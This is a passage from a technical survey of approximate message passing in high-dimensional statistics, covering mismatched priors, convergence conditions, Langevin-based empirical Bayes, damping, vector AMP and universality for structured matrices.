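State evolution now tracks one error for each group. AMP first recovers the seed. This removes the seed's interference from the next group's observations, and the lower noise there lets AMP get past its bottleneck. Recovery then moves from group to group, taking a number of steps proportional to L. The number of steps grows only like log L in variants where each group of observations also measures all earlier groups of coefficients. In the 2012 paper, Krzakala and colleagues tested such matrices with 40,000 coefficients, ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.5, where AMP with an ordinary matrix stops at an error of 0.131. With the seeded matrices, AMP recovered the signal, and the errors in all groups followed the prediction.

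Seeding does not help the Lasso. A seed can spread only if there is a better solution than the one where the algorithm is stuck, and soft thresholding has no such solution below the Lasso's threshold.

Donoho, Javanmard and Montanari (2011) proved in *Information-Theoretically Optimal Compressed Sensing via Spatial Coupling and Approximate Message Passing* that AMP with band-shaped matrices can recover a vector with k non-zero coefficients and a known distribution of values from only k observations plus a number that is negligible relative to p. If the coefficients take values in a fixed finite set, the total number of observations needed is negligible relative to p. For both sparse and discrete priors, when the observations have noise of variance σ², the mean squared error is at most a constant times σ².

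These matrices do not contradict the conjecture, because it concerns X with independent Gaussian entries. Engineers can use them in imaging or signal acquisition, where they may design the measurements, but an analyst who receives a table of patients and genetic markers cannot choose X.

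## Bayesian regression with a wrong or estimated prior

An analyst rarely knows the distribution of the coefficients. Bayes AMP can run with a guessed prior, and state evolution still predicts its error, but the recursion must track a second number. A wrong prior can also keep the estimates from converging, and the predicted error doesn't show this failure because it settles anyway.

### Two noise levels instead of one

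Suppose the analyst assumes that the coefficients follow a prior g and that the noise in y has variance σₐ². Let η(x; v) and Var(x; v) be the posterior mean and variance of a coefficient under the prior g, given a copy x of the coefficient with added Gaussian noise of variance v. Then η′(x; v) = Var(x; v)/v.

AMP needs a value of v at every step. The usual Bayesian version computes it from the assumed model:

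vₜ₊₁ = σₐ² + (vₜ/δ) ⟨η′(sₜ; vₜ)⟩.

This is a nominal noise level, and nothing forces it to equal the actual one. The vector sₜ still behaves like B + τₜZ, where B follows the true distribution of the coefficients, so state evolution becomes a pair of equations:

τ²ₜ₊₁ = σ² + (1/δ) E[(η(B + τₜZ; vₜ) − B)²]

vₜ₊₁ = σₐ² + (1/δ) E[Var(B + τₜZ; vₜ)].

The first equation needs vₜ because the denoiser depends on it, and the second needs τₜ because the denoiser's input does.

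When the model is right, the two equations coincide, because given the data, the true coefficients have the same distribution as a draw from the posterior. Their average squared distance from the posterior mean therefore equals the average posterior variance. Physicists call such relations Nishimori identities. They imply vₜ = τₜ² at every step, which gives the one-number recursion of the previous section.

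A normal prior with the wrong variance shows how far the two numbers can drift apart. Take the running example with δ = 2, σ² = 0.25 and true coefficients of variance 1, and let the analyst know σ². The fixed points are:

| Assumed prior variance | Nominal noise v | Actual noise τ² | Nominal error | Actual error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.320 | 0.451 | 0.140 | 0.402 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.390 | 0.390 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
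| 4 | 0.454 | 0.428 | 0.408 | 0.355 |

The nominal error is the average posterior variance under the assumed model, which the analyst would quote as the uncertainty. With too narrow a prior, the actual error is almost three times the nominal error. With too wide a prior, the nominal error is slightly larger than the actual error.

When the assumed prior is normal, these equations depend on the true coefficients only through E[B²], so the errors in the table would be the same if the coefficients were sparse with variance 1. *Performance of Bayesian linear regression in a model with mismatch* (2021) finds the same for the exact posterior mean.

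*Macroscopic Analysis of Vector Approximate Message Passing in a Model Mismatch Setting* (Takahashi and Kabashima, 2020) treats generalised linear models with a wrong prior, a wrong observation model or both. It analyses vector AMP, a relative of AMP for a wider class of matrices. With a mismatched model, the mean squared error alone no longer determines the next step, so Takahashi and Kabashima track the overlap of the estimate with the truth, the estimate's squared length and the posterior variance. They assume without proof that the messages are Gaussian. In their test, the observations were the signs of Xβ, while the assumed model had Gaussian noise and a Laplace prior. With 1,024 coefficients, the averages over 8,192 runs agreed closely with the predicted path.

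An analyst can also avoid the second equation by setting vₜ to the measured value ‖rₜ‖²/n, which tends to τₜ² whatever the prior. State evolution then needs to track only one number, as it did for the Lasso, but the analyst no longer controls the model's noise variance σₐ². Setting v = τ² at the fixed point gives σₐ² = τ²(1 − ω), where ω is the Onsager coefficient, so AMP solves the Bayesian problem for this σₐ², whatever the real σ² is. This relation is another form of the Lasso calibration λ = θ(1 − ω).

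### An error that settles while the estimates move

Suppose that τₜ² and vₜ have reached their limits τ² and v, and write η(x) for η(x; v). From the covariance rule for the errors Gₜ at different steps, one can then calculate how far the algorithm still moves. The σ² terms cancel, which leaves

E[(Gₜ₊₁ − Gₜ)²] = (1/δ) E[(η(B + Gₜ) − η(B + Gₜ₋₁))²].

If Gₜ and Gₜ₋₁ are close, the difference on the right is approximately η′ times (Gₜ − Gₜ₋₁), with η′ taken at the midpoint of the two inputs. The two errors have the same variance, so their difference is independent of their midpoint, and the expectation factorises:

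E[(Gₜ₊₁ − Gₜ)²] ≈ (1/δ) E[η′(B + τZ)²] · E[(Gₜ − Gₜ₋₁)²].

Successive iterates therefore approach each other when

(1/δ) E[η′(B + τZ)²] < 1.

This linearisation is valid only for iterates that are already close, but the conclusion holds more widely. The covariance at one step is a power series in the covariance at the previous step, with no negative coefficients. This function is therefore convex, and its graph lies above its tangent at τ². If the slope there is below 1, the covariance rises to τ² from any non-negative starting value. If the slope is above 1, the function has a second fixed point c below τ², and the covariance converges to c. Then b keeps moving by a mean squared distance of 2δ(τ² − c) at every step, although its error stays the same.

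For soft thresholding, η′ is either 0 or 1, so η′² = η′ and the factor is ω. The calibration gives ω < 1 for every positive penalty, which let Bayati and Montanari show that AMP's iterates approach the Lasso solution. *LASSO risk and phase transition under dependence* (2021) uses the same two-time covariances for the Lasso.

With the correct prior, the derivative of mmse(τ²) with respect to τ² is E[η′²], so the factor equals the slope of state evolution at its fixed point. This slope cannot exceed 1 at a fixed point to which the recursion converges, and the iterates converge along with the error. With a wrong prior, convergence of the error no longer guarantees convergence of the iterates.

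A badly wrong prior can make the actual error much larger than the nominal error. Suppose the true coefficients are standard normal, with δ = 2 and σ² = 0.05, but the analyst assumes that each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The denoiser is then tanh(x/v), and the two equations converge in about ten steps to v = 0.076 and τ² = 0.334. The actual mean squared error is 0.57, while the nominal error is 0.053. The correct prior would have given an actual error of 0.084.

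At this fixed point the factor is 3.0. The covariance between successive errors settles at about 0.233 instead of 0.334, and the mean squared distance between successive estimates is about 0.41. Most of the estimated coefficients are close to +1 or −1, so roughly a tenth of them change sign at every step. State evolution is still exact for each fixed step, but a stopping rule that waits for the estimate to stop changing would never trigger, and the sign the analyst reports for a coefficient can depend on when the run ends. Averaging the vectors sₜ over many steps helps a little, since it lowers their noise variance from 0.334 towards 0.233.

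### Replica symmetry and the de Almeida–Thouless condition

Physicists knew this inequality long before AMP. The overlap of two independent draws from the posterior for the same data is their inner product divided by p. If the overlap is nearly the same for almost every pair of draws when p is large, the posterior is replica symmetric. Replicas are the identical copies of a system that the replica method introduces to average a logarithm. Under replica symmetry breaking, the overlap varies from pair to pair. In the usual picture, the posterior splits into many distant clusters, and two vectors from the same cluster are more alike than two from different clusters. No single (v, τ²) describes such a posterior, and the fixed-point equations are no longer reliable for its mean.

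In 1978 de Almeida and Thouless worked out when the replica-symmetric solution of a spin glass becomes unstable to small differences between replicas. For Bayesian linear regression, their criterion for stability is (1/δ) E[η′²] ≤ 1, the same condition just derived for AMP. Both calculations determine whether a small difference grows, either between two replicas or between two successive AMP iterates.

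In the spin glass of the first section, Bolthausen's iteration converges when the de Almeida–Thouless condition holds. Without an external field, the condition holds above a critical temperature. According to Montanari, physicists expect Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard family of sampling methods, to converge quickly above the same temperature and to fail below it.

Takahashi and Kabashima proved the equivalence for vector AMP by comparing the growth of small perturbations with the replica calculation. They tested it on a classification problem with purely random labels, where the assumed model required weights of ±1 that classify every row correctly. Earlier work had put the start of replica symmetry breaking at δ ≈ 1.015. Takahashi and Kabashima ran the algorithm on 100 problems at each of seven sizes, from 64 to 4,096 weights, for up to 10,000 iterations. At the larger sizes, nearly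 all runs converged until δ was close to this value, and nearly all failed above it.

Two other models behave the same way. In low-rank matrix estimation, *Approximate Survey Propagation for Statistical Inference* (2018) reports that AMP converges in fewer than 100 iterations well inside the stable region, that convergence slows sharply near the edge, and that AMP does not converge outside it. The paper also notes that stability does not guarantee a good estimate, since AMP can converge to one worse than a random guess. *The planted XY model* (2022), on recovering unknown angles, compares 40 AMP runs on 1,000 variables with state evolution, which tracks the averages correctly even where the individual estimates never converge.

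If an AMP run doesn't converge, the model may be wrong, but the matrix X may also be the cause. *On Convergence of Approximate Message Passing* (2014) shows that AMP can diverge even with the correct prior if the mean of the entries of X is far enough from zero.

### Learning the prior and the noise level during the run

An analyst who knows the family of the prior but not its parameters can estimate them while AMP runs. The classical method is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between computing the posterior with the current parameters and choosing the parameters that maximise the average log prior density under that posterior. AMP already produces an approximate posterior for each coefficient at every step, so the extra work is small. For the sparse Gaussian prior, the new fraction of non-zero coefficients is the average of the probabilities w(x) over the coordinates. Krzakala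 and colleagues combined AMP with such updates in 2012.

State evolution covers these methods with little change. Each parameter update is an average over p coordinates, which is exactly what the theorem predicts, so the parameters follow a deterministic path and the recursion gains one equation for each of them. Suppose the prior is normal with unknown variance u, the true variance is 1, and the analyst sets vₜ = ‖rₜ‖²/n. The update averages η² + Var, which gives

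uₜ₊₁ = λₜ²(1 + τₜ²) + λₜτₜ², where λₜ = uₜ/(uₜ + τₜ²).

The only positive fixed point is u = 1. With δ = 2, σ² = 0.25 and a starting guess of u = 4, the recursion gives:

| Step t | Effective noise τₜ² | Prior variance uₜ | Mean squared error of bₜ₊₁ | The same with the prior known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.750 | 4.00 | 0.557 | 0.429 |
| 1 | 0.528 | 1.87 | 0.370 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.435 | 1.34 | 0.308 | 0.290 |
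| 3 | 0.404 | 1.15 | 0.289 | 0.283 |
| limit | 0.390 | 1.00 | 0.281 | 0.281 |

The wrong guess delays progress by a step or two but doesn't change the limit. The same run also estimates the noise variance as (1 − ωₜ)‖rₜ‖²/n, which tends to σ² as the prior becomes correct and the recursion settles. This works well because the family is simple. With mixtures, learning can end at the wrong parameters, as the Langevin examples below show.

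Some recent methods do without a parametric family. Tweedie's formula states that

η(x) = x + τ² (log f)′(x),

where f is the density of the noisy copy B + τZ. The function (log f)′ is the score of f. Given example signals, a neural network can learn the score by adding Gaussian noise to them and training to predict that noise, a method known as denoising score matching, and no formula for the prior is necessary.

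The Onsager term still needs the average derivative of η, which is awkward to compute for a network. Integration by parts turns it into 1 − τ²E[((log f)′)²], so the average squared score is enough. Wadayama and Takahashi (2026), in *Score-Based VAMP with Fisher-Information-Based Onsager Correction*, build a version of vector AMP on this identity. (The expected squared score is the Fisher information of the title.)

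In generalised AMP, the function applied to the fitted values is often the difficult one, because it depends on how the observations arise. Furudoi, Takahashi and Ochiai (2026), in *State-Evolution-based Score Matching for Generalized Approximate Message Passing*, train a network for this function. The training examples must have the same distribution as the function's inputs during a run, and state evolution supplies that distribution without running the algorithm. Training requires only the ability to simulate an observation from a fitted value. They prove that, with ideal training, AMP with the network matches Bayes-optimal generalised AMP in the limit. They also point out that related score-based methods trained their networks as if the inputs were the signal plus independent Gaussian noise, which is generally false on the output side of generalised AMP.

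A network is never trained perfectly, and its errors act like a wrong prior. The nominal and actual noise can then differ again.

### Langevin sampling with a fixed prior

AMP approximates the posterior mean. To draw samples from the posterior, one can add noise to gradient descent. Langevin sampling with the assumed prior g follows

db(t) = [Xᵀ(y − Xb(t))/σ² + (log g)′(b(t))] dt + √2 dM(t),

where M consists of p independent Brownian motions and (log g)′ acts on each coordinate. The bracket is the gradient of the log posterior density, and the noise has exactly the strength at which the posterior is the stationary distribution.

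Fan, Ko and colleagues (2025) analysed this sampler and an adaptive version of it in two companion papers, both titled *Dynamical mean-field analysis of adaptive Langevin diffusions*. In the notation used for gradient flow, their equation for a typical coefficient is

db(t) = [(B − b(t))/σ² + (log g)′(b(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t,s)(B − b(s)) ds + U(t)] dt + √2 dM(t).

The new terms are the prior's pull and the Brownian motion, and the factor 1/σ² now also multiplies the loss derivative. As before, U is a Gaussian process and K is a response function, and both come from the companion equation for a fitted value. Fan and colleagues prove that, for matrices with independent, light-tailed entries, the empirical distribution of the p coefficient paths converges to the distribution of this path over any fixed time interval.

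Under suitable conditions, the correlation between b(t) and b(s) eventually depends only on the elapsed time t − s. The response to a small push then equals minus the derivative of the correlation, which physicists call the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. Fan and colleagues show that, in this case, the long-time limit has B drawn from the true distribution and b drawn from the posterior given x = B + τZ, under the prior g and noise variance v. Here v and τ² solve the pair of fixed-point equations from the start of this section, with σₐ² = σ².

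At long times the memory kernel is a mixture of decaying exponentials, so the proof replaces the memory with auxiliary variables, one to reproduce each exponential. Each variable is coupled to b and relaxes at its own rate. The enlarged system has no memory, and its stationary distribution has an explicit formula. Most of the technical work is showing that the error from this replacement does not build up over time.

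To guarantee the conditions, Fan and colleagues assume that the posterior satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, which makes the sampler converge exponentially fast at a rate independent of p. They verify the inequality when g is strongly log-concave, when the noise is high enough, or when there are enough observations per coefficient. In these settings, the result also proves the replica formulas for the errors of a wrong-prior posterior. The closest earlier proof required a log-concave posterior. The theorem identifies the solution of the equations that the sampler reaches, which may not be the only one.

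A single posterior sample has a larger error than the posterior mean because the posterior's spread adds to the mean's error. For the prior with variance 0.25 in the first table, the predicted squared error of a sample is 0.140 + 0.402 = 0.542.

Fan, Misiakiewicz and colleagues (2026) extend the method to spin glasses whose coupling matrix has uniformly random eigenvectors. For ±1 spins, they obtain the replica-symmetric formula when all eigenvalues are below ½ in absolute value.

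The correct prior may not help if the algorithm converges slowly. *Marvels and Pitfalls of the Langevin Algorithm in Noisy High-dimensional Inference* (2018) studies Langevin sampling for a signal hidden in a noisy matrix and a noisy tensor. When the sampler gets trapped in a glassy region, it never reaches equilibrium, and the Nishimori identities, which hold at every step of Bayes AMP, fail along its path.

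### A prior that adapts to the sample

Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the same data that they use to estimate the coefficients. The natural target is the marginal likelihood, the probability density of y after averaging over the coefficients. Its gradient with respect to a prior parameter α is the posterior average of Σⱼ ∂ log g(bⱼ, α)/∂α, which is intractable in general. The adaptive sampler replaces the posterior average with the current sample:

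dα/dt = (1/p) Σⱼ ∂ log g(bⱼ(t), α)/∂α,

and runs this equation alongside the Langevin equation, which uses the current α in its prior. If α is the mean of a normal prior, for example, it drifts towards the average of the current coefficients.

At any moment b(t) is only one sample, and it may be far from the posterior. Earlier analyses used many parallel samplers, or an idealised version that averages over all possible runs. Fan and colleagues prove that a single run is enough, because averaging over the p coordinates replaces averaging over runs. In the limit α follows a deterministic path, which enters the mean-field equation through (log g)′.

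If this path stays in a bounded region where the log-Sobolev inequality holds uniformly, α approaches the set of critical points of F(α), the limit of the negative log marginal likelihood divided by p. F has a formula in terms of the fixed-point pair (v, τ²). The time needed to get within a given distance of this set does not grow with n or p, whereas an earlier analysis of a similar algorithm had a bound that grew linearly with them. If the family contains the true prior, the true parameter minimises F. If F also has no other critical point, empirical Bayes is consistent, meaning it recovers the true parameter in the limit.

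For a normal prior with known variance 1/a and unknown mean α, one line shows this. At a critical point, α must equal the average posterior mean, which is a weighted average of α and the true mean α*:

α = [a/(a + 1/v)] α + [(1/v)/(a + 1/v)] α*,

and the only solution is α = α*. For priors that shift a fixed, strongly log-concave density by an unknown amount, Fan and colleagues show that F is strongly convex, so the answer is again unique.

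Estimation can fail when the prior is a mixture. One experiment used a prior with two equally likely normal components, of variances 1 and 0.25, whose true means were −1 and 1. The noise variance was σ² = 0.25, the larger of n and p was 5,000, and δ ranged from 0.25 to 4. For every δ, F had two local minima, one at the true means and one near the swapped means (1, −1). The sampler moved smoothly to one or the other, depending on where it started. As δ fell, the difference in F between the two minima shrank towards zero, so the true means became harder to identify from the data. An analyst would have to start from several initial values and compare the likelihoods.

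A second experiment, with σ² = 0.04, fixed three normal components with mean 0 and variances 0.04, 1 and 25, and learned their weights, whose true values were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The true weights were the only critical point for every δ tested, from 0.5 to 4, and the sampler found them from several starting points when δ was at least 0.75. At δ = 0.5 it failed to reach them from random starting points in the time allowed, but it converged when started at the true coefficients with nearly correct weights. At small δ, F becomes very flat along priors that share the same mean and variance, so any feature of the prior beyond its variance is hard to learn.

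Fan and colleagues prove the log-Sobolev condition for these mixtures only when δ is large. In that regime, the critical points of F match those of the much simpler problem of fitting the same mixture to direct observations B + σZ. At the smaller values of δ, they found that the de Almeida–Thouless condition held at every parameter value they plotted, so they conjecture that their formula for F is correct there too.

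## Data matrices and update functions outside the original theorem

The theorem of Bayati and Montanari assumes that the data matrix has independent Gaussian entries with mean zero, and that the update functions are Lipschitz and act on each coordinate separately. Real data often have correlated columns and non-zero means, and many useful update functions are discontinuous or mix coordinates. Some of these departures make no difference in the high-dimensional limit, while others require a different correction term or make the algorithm diverge.

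### A small mean in the entries

*On Convergence of Approximate Message Passing* studies a simple matrix on which AMP fails. Its entries are independent Gaussians whose mean is γ/√p times their standard deviation. With p = 10,000 coefficients and γ = 3, the mean is 3% of the standard deviation, which is hard to notice in a single column.

These small means add up. Let Dₜ be the average of β − bₜ over the coefficients. The mean part of X adds γDₜ/√δ to every entry of the residual, and multiplication by Xᵀ turns this into a shift of γ²Dₜ in every coordinate of sₜ. A typical coordinate of sₜ then behaves like

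B + γ²Dₜ + τₜZ, with τₜ² = σ² + (1/δ)(mₜ + γ²Dₜ²),

where mₜ is the mean squared error of bₜ. State evolution has to track Dₜ as well:

Dₜ₊₁ = E[B − ηₜ(B + γ²Dₜ + τₜZ)].

With the correct prior, an average error of exactly zero stays at zero, and γ then has no effect. The recursion started from D₀ = 0 therefore predicts that AMP works for every γ. However, this prediction is unstable. For small Dₜ and a prior that is symmetric around zero,

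Dₜ₊₁ ≈ −γ² [mmse(τₜ²)/τₜ²] Dₜ,

because the average slope of the Bayes denoiser is mmse(τₜ²)/τₜ². The minus sign means that the algorithm overshoots. Every coefficient reacts to the same shift at the same moment, so together they overcorrect, and if the factor is larger than 1 in size the error grows at each step.

The ratio mmse(τ²)/τ² also determines where Bayes AMP gets stuck. For a sparse Gaussian prior with 10% non-zero coefficients, the ratio peaks at about 0.207 and tends to 0.1 as the noise goes to zero. When the observations have almost no noise, γ therefore has two critical values, 1/√0.207 ≈ 2.197 and 1/√0.1 ≈ 3.162. The average error always shrinks when γ is below 2.197. Between the two values it grows for part of the run and then shrinks again, and above 3.162 it grows throughout.

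In a real run, Dₜ is never exactly zero, because averages over p coefficients fluctuate by about 1/√p. In the running example, with a normal prior, δ = 2 and σ² = 0.25, the critical value is 1/√0.719 ≈ 1.18. With γ = 2, the first four steps multiply the average error by about 2.3, 2.7, 2.8 and 2.9. A fluctuation of 0.03, typical for 1,000 coefficients, grows to 1.5 after four steps. With a million coefficients, the typical fluctuation takes seven steps to exceed 1, so a larger problem delays the failure only slightly.

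The paper's experiments used 10% non-zero coefficients, δ = 0.3 and between 1,000 and 16,000 coefficients. The success rate started to drop near γ = 2.197, and the drop was sharper for larger problems. In theory the drop should move towards γ = 3.162 for very large p, but this was not visible at the sizes tested, so 2.197 is the practical limit. Yes-or-no features can easily exceed this limit. The hospital records that Bayati and Montanari used had γ of about 12 before they standardised the columns.

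The mean also shows up in the eigenvalues of XᵀX. It adds to X a matrix of rank one with singular value γ, and if γ is larger than δ^(−1/4) this produces one eigenvalue outside the Marchenko–Pastur range, at

(1 + γ²)(1/δ + γ²)/γ².

For a linear denoiser η(x) = ax, AMP acts on each eigenvector of XᵀX separately, and a short calculation shows that it converges only if every eigenvalue is below

(1 + a)(1 + a/δ)/a.

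In the running example a = 0.719 and this limit is 3.25. The isolated eigenvalue reaches 3.25 when γ = 1.18, so both calculations give the same critical mean. The limit is never below the top of the Marchenko–Pastur range, (1 + 1/√δ)², which is 2.91 here. A matrix with independent zero-mean entries therefore never causes this kind of divergence. Besides a nonzero mean, anything else that produces a large isolated eigenvalue, such as a factor shared by all features, can also make AMP diverge.

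### Centring, damping and sequential updates

The usual remedy is to subtract the mean from each column of X and from y. Since the model is linear, the centred data satisfy the same equation with the same β. Centring is not always possible, for example in dictionary learning, because the matrix is unknown.

Damping, which most AMP software offers, is a more general remedy. It moves only part of the way to the new estimate:

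bₜ₊₁ = ζ ηₜ(sₜ) + (1 − ζ) bₜ, with ζ between 0 and 1.

With the appropriate correction terms, damping changes the factor for the average error from −γ²a to 1 − ζ(1 + γ²a), where a is again the average slope of the denoiser. For γ = 2 in the running example, the factor is −2.88 without damping, −0.94 with ζ = 0.5 and −0.16 with ζ = 0.3.

Damping also changes state evolution. The estimate bₜ now depends on all earlier vectors sₖ, so the residual needs one Onsager term for each earlier step, as in the reduction of gradient descent to AMP. The coefficients are

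cₜₖ = (ζ/δ)(1 − ζ)^(t−1−k) ⟨η′ₖ(sₖ)⟩.

The error after t steps then depends on the covariances between steps. When the matrix entries have zero mean, damping only slows convergence in the running example. With ζ = 0.5, the mean squared errors after one and two steps are 0.571 and 0.411, compared with 0.429 and 0.317 for undamped AMP. Ignoring the covariance between the two steps would give 0.355 instead of 0.411. If an implementation damps the estimate but keeps a single Onsager term, the recursion no longer describes the intermediate steps. The fixed points are the same in every case, because bₜ₊₁ = bₜ implies b = η(s) for any ζ and the coefficients cₜₖ add up to the ordinary Onsager coefficient.

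*On Convergence of Approximate Message Passing* reports mixed results on damping. It describes good convergence for γ slightly above 3.162, but in a test with 10,000 coefficients damped AMP diverged once γ passed 2.3. Learning the parameters of the prior by expectation-maximisation during the run also helped. This pushes the run back towards the state where the nominal and actual errors agree and the average error is zero.

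In the same test, updating the coefficients one at a time in random order converged quickly even for large γ. This version uses the messages of belief propagation, from which AMP derives, and takes about as much computation as parallel updates. Each update uses the average error left by the previous one, so the coefficients no longer overshoot together. But state evolution describes parallel updates, so it does not predict the steps of this version. The paper also warns that sequential updates are not guaranteed to converge for every matrix.

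### Onsager terms for an arbitrary spectrum

Centring doesn't help if the columns are correlated or if some combinations of features barely vary. A common model for such data is the rotationally invariant matrix

X = OΛQᵀ,

where O and Q are independent, uniformly random orthogonal matrices and Λ holds the singular values. The singular values can follow any distribution, while the singular vectors have no preferred direction. Independent Gaussian entries are a special case, in which the eigenvalues of XᵀX follow the Marchenko–Pastur law.

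The single Onsager term is correct only for that law. Zhong, Wang and Fan (2021), in *Approximate Message Passing for orthogonally invariant ensembles*, derive the terms for other spectra. For a symmetric matrix W with random eigenvectors, their iteration is

zₜ = Wuₜ − Σₛ bₜₛuₛ, with s running from 1 to t,

where uₜ is a function of earlier z's. If each uₜ depends only on the latest iterate zₜ₋₁, and dₜ is the average derivative of that function, the coefficients are

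bₜₛ = κₜ₋ₛ₊₁ dₜ dₜ₋₁ ⋯ dₛ₊₁.

The numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … are the free cumulants of the eigenvalue distribution and can be computed from its moments; κ₁ is the mean and κ₂ the variance. For a Gaussian matrix only κ₂ is non-zero, which leaves the one term in Bolthausen's iteration. For other spectra, every earlier iterate can contribute. The covariances between steps have similar extra terms, so the variance of the noise at one step depends on the whole history. Zhong and colleagues treat rectangular matrices in the same way. They assume that W has no isolated eigenvalues outside the main range.

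Gorini, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Universality of first-order methods on random and deterministic matrices*, explain where these terms come from. The correction for coordinate i is a sum over paths that start and end at i and visit no other coordinate more than once. Through these paths, earlier values of coordinate i influence its later values. In a Gaussian matrix, only the paths that go to one other coordinate and straight back contribute, and they give the sum of squared entries in Schniter's derivation. In other matrices, longer paths contribute too. Their version of AMP computes the correction from the matrix entries, so it does not need a formula for a particular random model.

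### Vector AMP

Another solution is to design the steps so that they need no Onsager terms. Orthogonal AMP and vector AMP are two closely related algorithms that do this. For the linear model with a known prior, vector AMP starts from u₀ = 0 and v₀ = E[B²], and repeats

sₜ = uₜ + cₜ(XᵀX + (σ²/vₜ)I)⁻¹Xᵀ(y − Xuₜ)

bₜ = ηₜ(sₜ)

uₜ₊₁ = (bₜ − aₜsₜ)/(1 − aₜ).

Here ηₜ is the conditional mean for noise variance τₜ², and aₜ is its average derivative. The first line is a ridge regression centered at uₜ, with its correction multiplied by cₜ, where 1/cₜ is the average of μ/(μ + σ²/vₜ) over the eigenvalues μ of XᵀX. The vector bₜ is the estimate of β, and uₜ₊₁ is an adjusted version of bₜ used in the next ridge step.

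State evolution for this algorithm is

τₜ² = vₜ(cₜ − 1) and vₜ₊₁ = aₜτₜ²/(1 − aₜ), with aₜ = mmse(τₜ²)/τₜ².

As before, sₜ behaves like B + τₜZ, and vₜ is the mean squared error of uₜ. The spectrum of X enters only through cₜ.

The choice of cₜ makes the ridge step trace-free. Apart from the observation noise, the error in sₜ is a matrix M times the error in uₜ. M has random eigenvectors and its eigenvalues average zero, so its diagonal entries are close to zero. This part of each coordinate's error is therefore almost entirely a sum of many small contributions from the other coordinates, which is approximately normal. The last line of the algorithm makes the denoising step divergence-free, meaning that its average derivative is zero. By Stein's lemma, the error in uₜ₊₁ is then uncorrelated with the noise in sₜ, so it can be treated as new error in the next step. Orthogonal AMP allows any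 trace-free linear step and any divergence-free denoiser.

For a normal prior with variance 1, δ = 2, σ² = 0.25 and independent Gaussian entries, vector AMP's first ridge step gives τ₀² = 0.390, the limit that ordinary AMP approaches over several steps. If instead half of the eigenvalues of XᵀX are 1.9 and the other half 0.1, so that their average is still 1, vector AMP's recursion gives τ₀² = 0.710 and a mean squared error of 0.415, the lowest possible for this matrix. Ordinary AMP, with denoisers chosen by its own recursion, converges to the same estimate because all eigenvalues are below 3.25, but its recursion predicts an error of 0.281, about a third too low.

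Each ridge step requires solving a linear system with p unknowns. An implementation can compute the singular value decomposition of X once and reuse it, but for very large matrices even that may take too much computation.

### Optimal estimation when the observations are not linear

*Optimal Estimation in Orthogonally Invariant Generalized Linear Models* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to generalised linear models. Its algorithm applies the same adjustment to the fitted values as to the coefficients, and uses a Bayes denoiser for each.

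In many of these models the algorithm cannot start from zero. In phase retrieval with y = |x·β|, for example, β and −β fit the data equally well, so an estimate of zero never moves. An informative start has to come from the data, but earlier theorems for these matrices required a start that is independent of X. Zhang and colleagues start from the leading eigenvector of

Σᵢ T(yᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where T gives more weight to rows whose observation suggests a large value of |xᵢ·β|. They show that this eigenvector is close to the output of many steps of a linearised version of the same algorithm. State evolution can therefore describe the start as well as the later steps.

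The starting estimate is correlated with β as soon as δ exceeds the value that physicists conjecture to be the minimum for any polynomial-time algorithm. This value depends on the spectrum only through the first two moments of the eigenvalues of XᵀX. The fixed points of the full algorithm satisfy the same equations as the conjectured Bayes error. If there is only one fixed point, the algorithm's error equals the conjectured Bayes error. If there are several, the algorithm can stop at a worse one, and for some spectra this happens even with a normal prior. In two of the three examples, the posterior mean recovers β perfectly in a range of δ where the algorithm is ineffective.

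The theory also predicted the algorithm's accuracy well for phase retrieval on two gene-expression matrices, one from skin with 701 columns and one from muscle with 803. The coefficients were simulated, and the measured spectrum replaced the theoretical one. Generalised AMP, which is optimal among first-order methods for independent Gaussian entries, did worse than both gradient descent and its starting point. The theory was also accurate for matrices from optical imaging, with an image of a truck as the coefficients.

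The theorems assume that the singular values stay within a bounded range away from zero, with no outliers. The denoisers also require knowing the prior and how the observations are generated, though one can often estimate a fixed number of unknown parameters from the data.

### Universality for independent entries

Universality results identify matrices that have the same limit as a random model. They may explain why predictions for random matrices also worked on some real ones.

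The oldest extensions replace the Gaussian entries with independent entries from another distribution. For coordinate-wise Lipschitz update functions, state evolution stays the same if the new distribution has the same mean and variance and light enough tails. The first proofs covered polynomial update functions, and later ones covered Lipschitz functions directly. Gorini and colleagues state a version for symmetric matrices whose entries, multiplied by √n, follow a fixed distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and finite moments of every order.

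A very sparse matrix violates this condition. Suppose each entry of X is non-zero with probability 5/n, in which case it is +1/√5 or −1/√5 with equal probability. The mean is zero and the variance is 1/n, but the fourth moment of √n times an entry is n/5, which grows without limit. A column has five non-zero entries on average, and about 0.7% of the columns have none. The data contain no information about the coefficients of those columns, but state evolution assigns the same effective noise to every coefficient.

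### Matrices with little or no randomness

Several groups have proved universality for semi-random matrices, in which a fixed matrix H receives only random signs and a random reordering of its rows and columns. Gorini and colleagues describe a version for symmetric H. It requires that the off-diagonal entries of H, its powers and certain related products go to zero, and that certain averages of the diagonal entries of such products converge. Under these conditions, AMP has the same limit as it does on a rotationally invariant matrix with the same averages.

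A matrix that swaps coordinates 1 and 2, coordinates 3 and 4, and so on illustrates why small entries matter. Half of its eigenvalues are +1 and half are −1, as for a uniformly random symmetric orthogonal matrix with this spectrum, but its non-zero entries equal 1. Even with random signs and a random order, it only moves coordinates and flips some signs. It therefore maps a vector of +1s and −1s to another such vector, whereas the uniformly random matrix would turn it into approximately normal values.

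Gorini and colleagues study deterministic symmetric orthogonal matrices whose entries are all at most about 1/√n in size. Examples include the Walsh–Hadamard matrix, with entries ±1/√n, and the discrete sine and cosine transforms. They first centre the matrix by subtracting the row and column means, which they call puncturing. They then prove that, after a fixed number of steps, any first-order method with polynomial update functions has the same limit as on a punctured random orthogonal matrix. This settles part of a conjecture that the physicists Marinari, Parisi and Ritort made in 1994.

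The Walsh–Hadamard matrix without puncturing is a counterexample. Its first row is constant, so multiplying the matrix by the all-ones vector gives √n in the first coordinate and zero everywhere else. The squared entries of the result average 1, as for a random matrix, but the fourth powers average n. Practitioners had seen AMP diverge on such matrices, and Gorini and colleagues attribute this to the first row's alignment with the all-ones vector. The non-zero mean has the same effect, and centring removes both problems.

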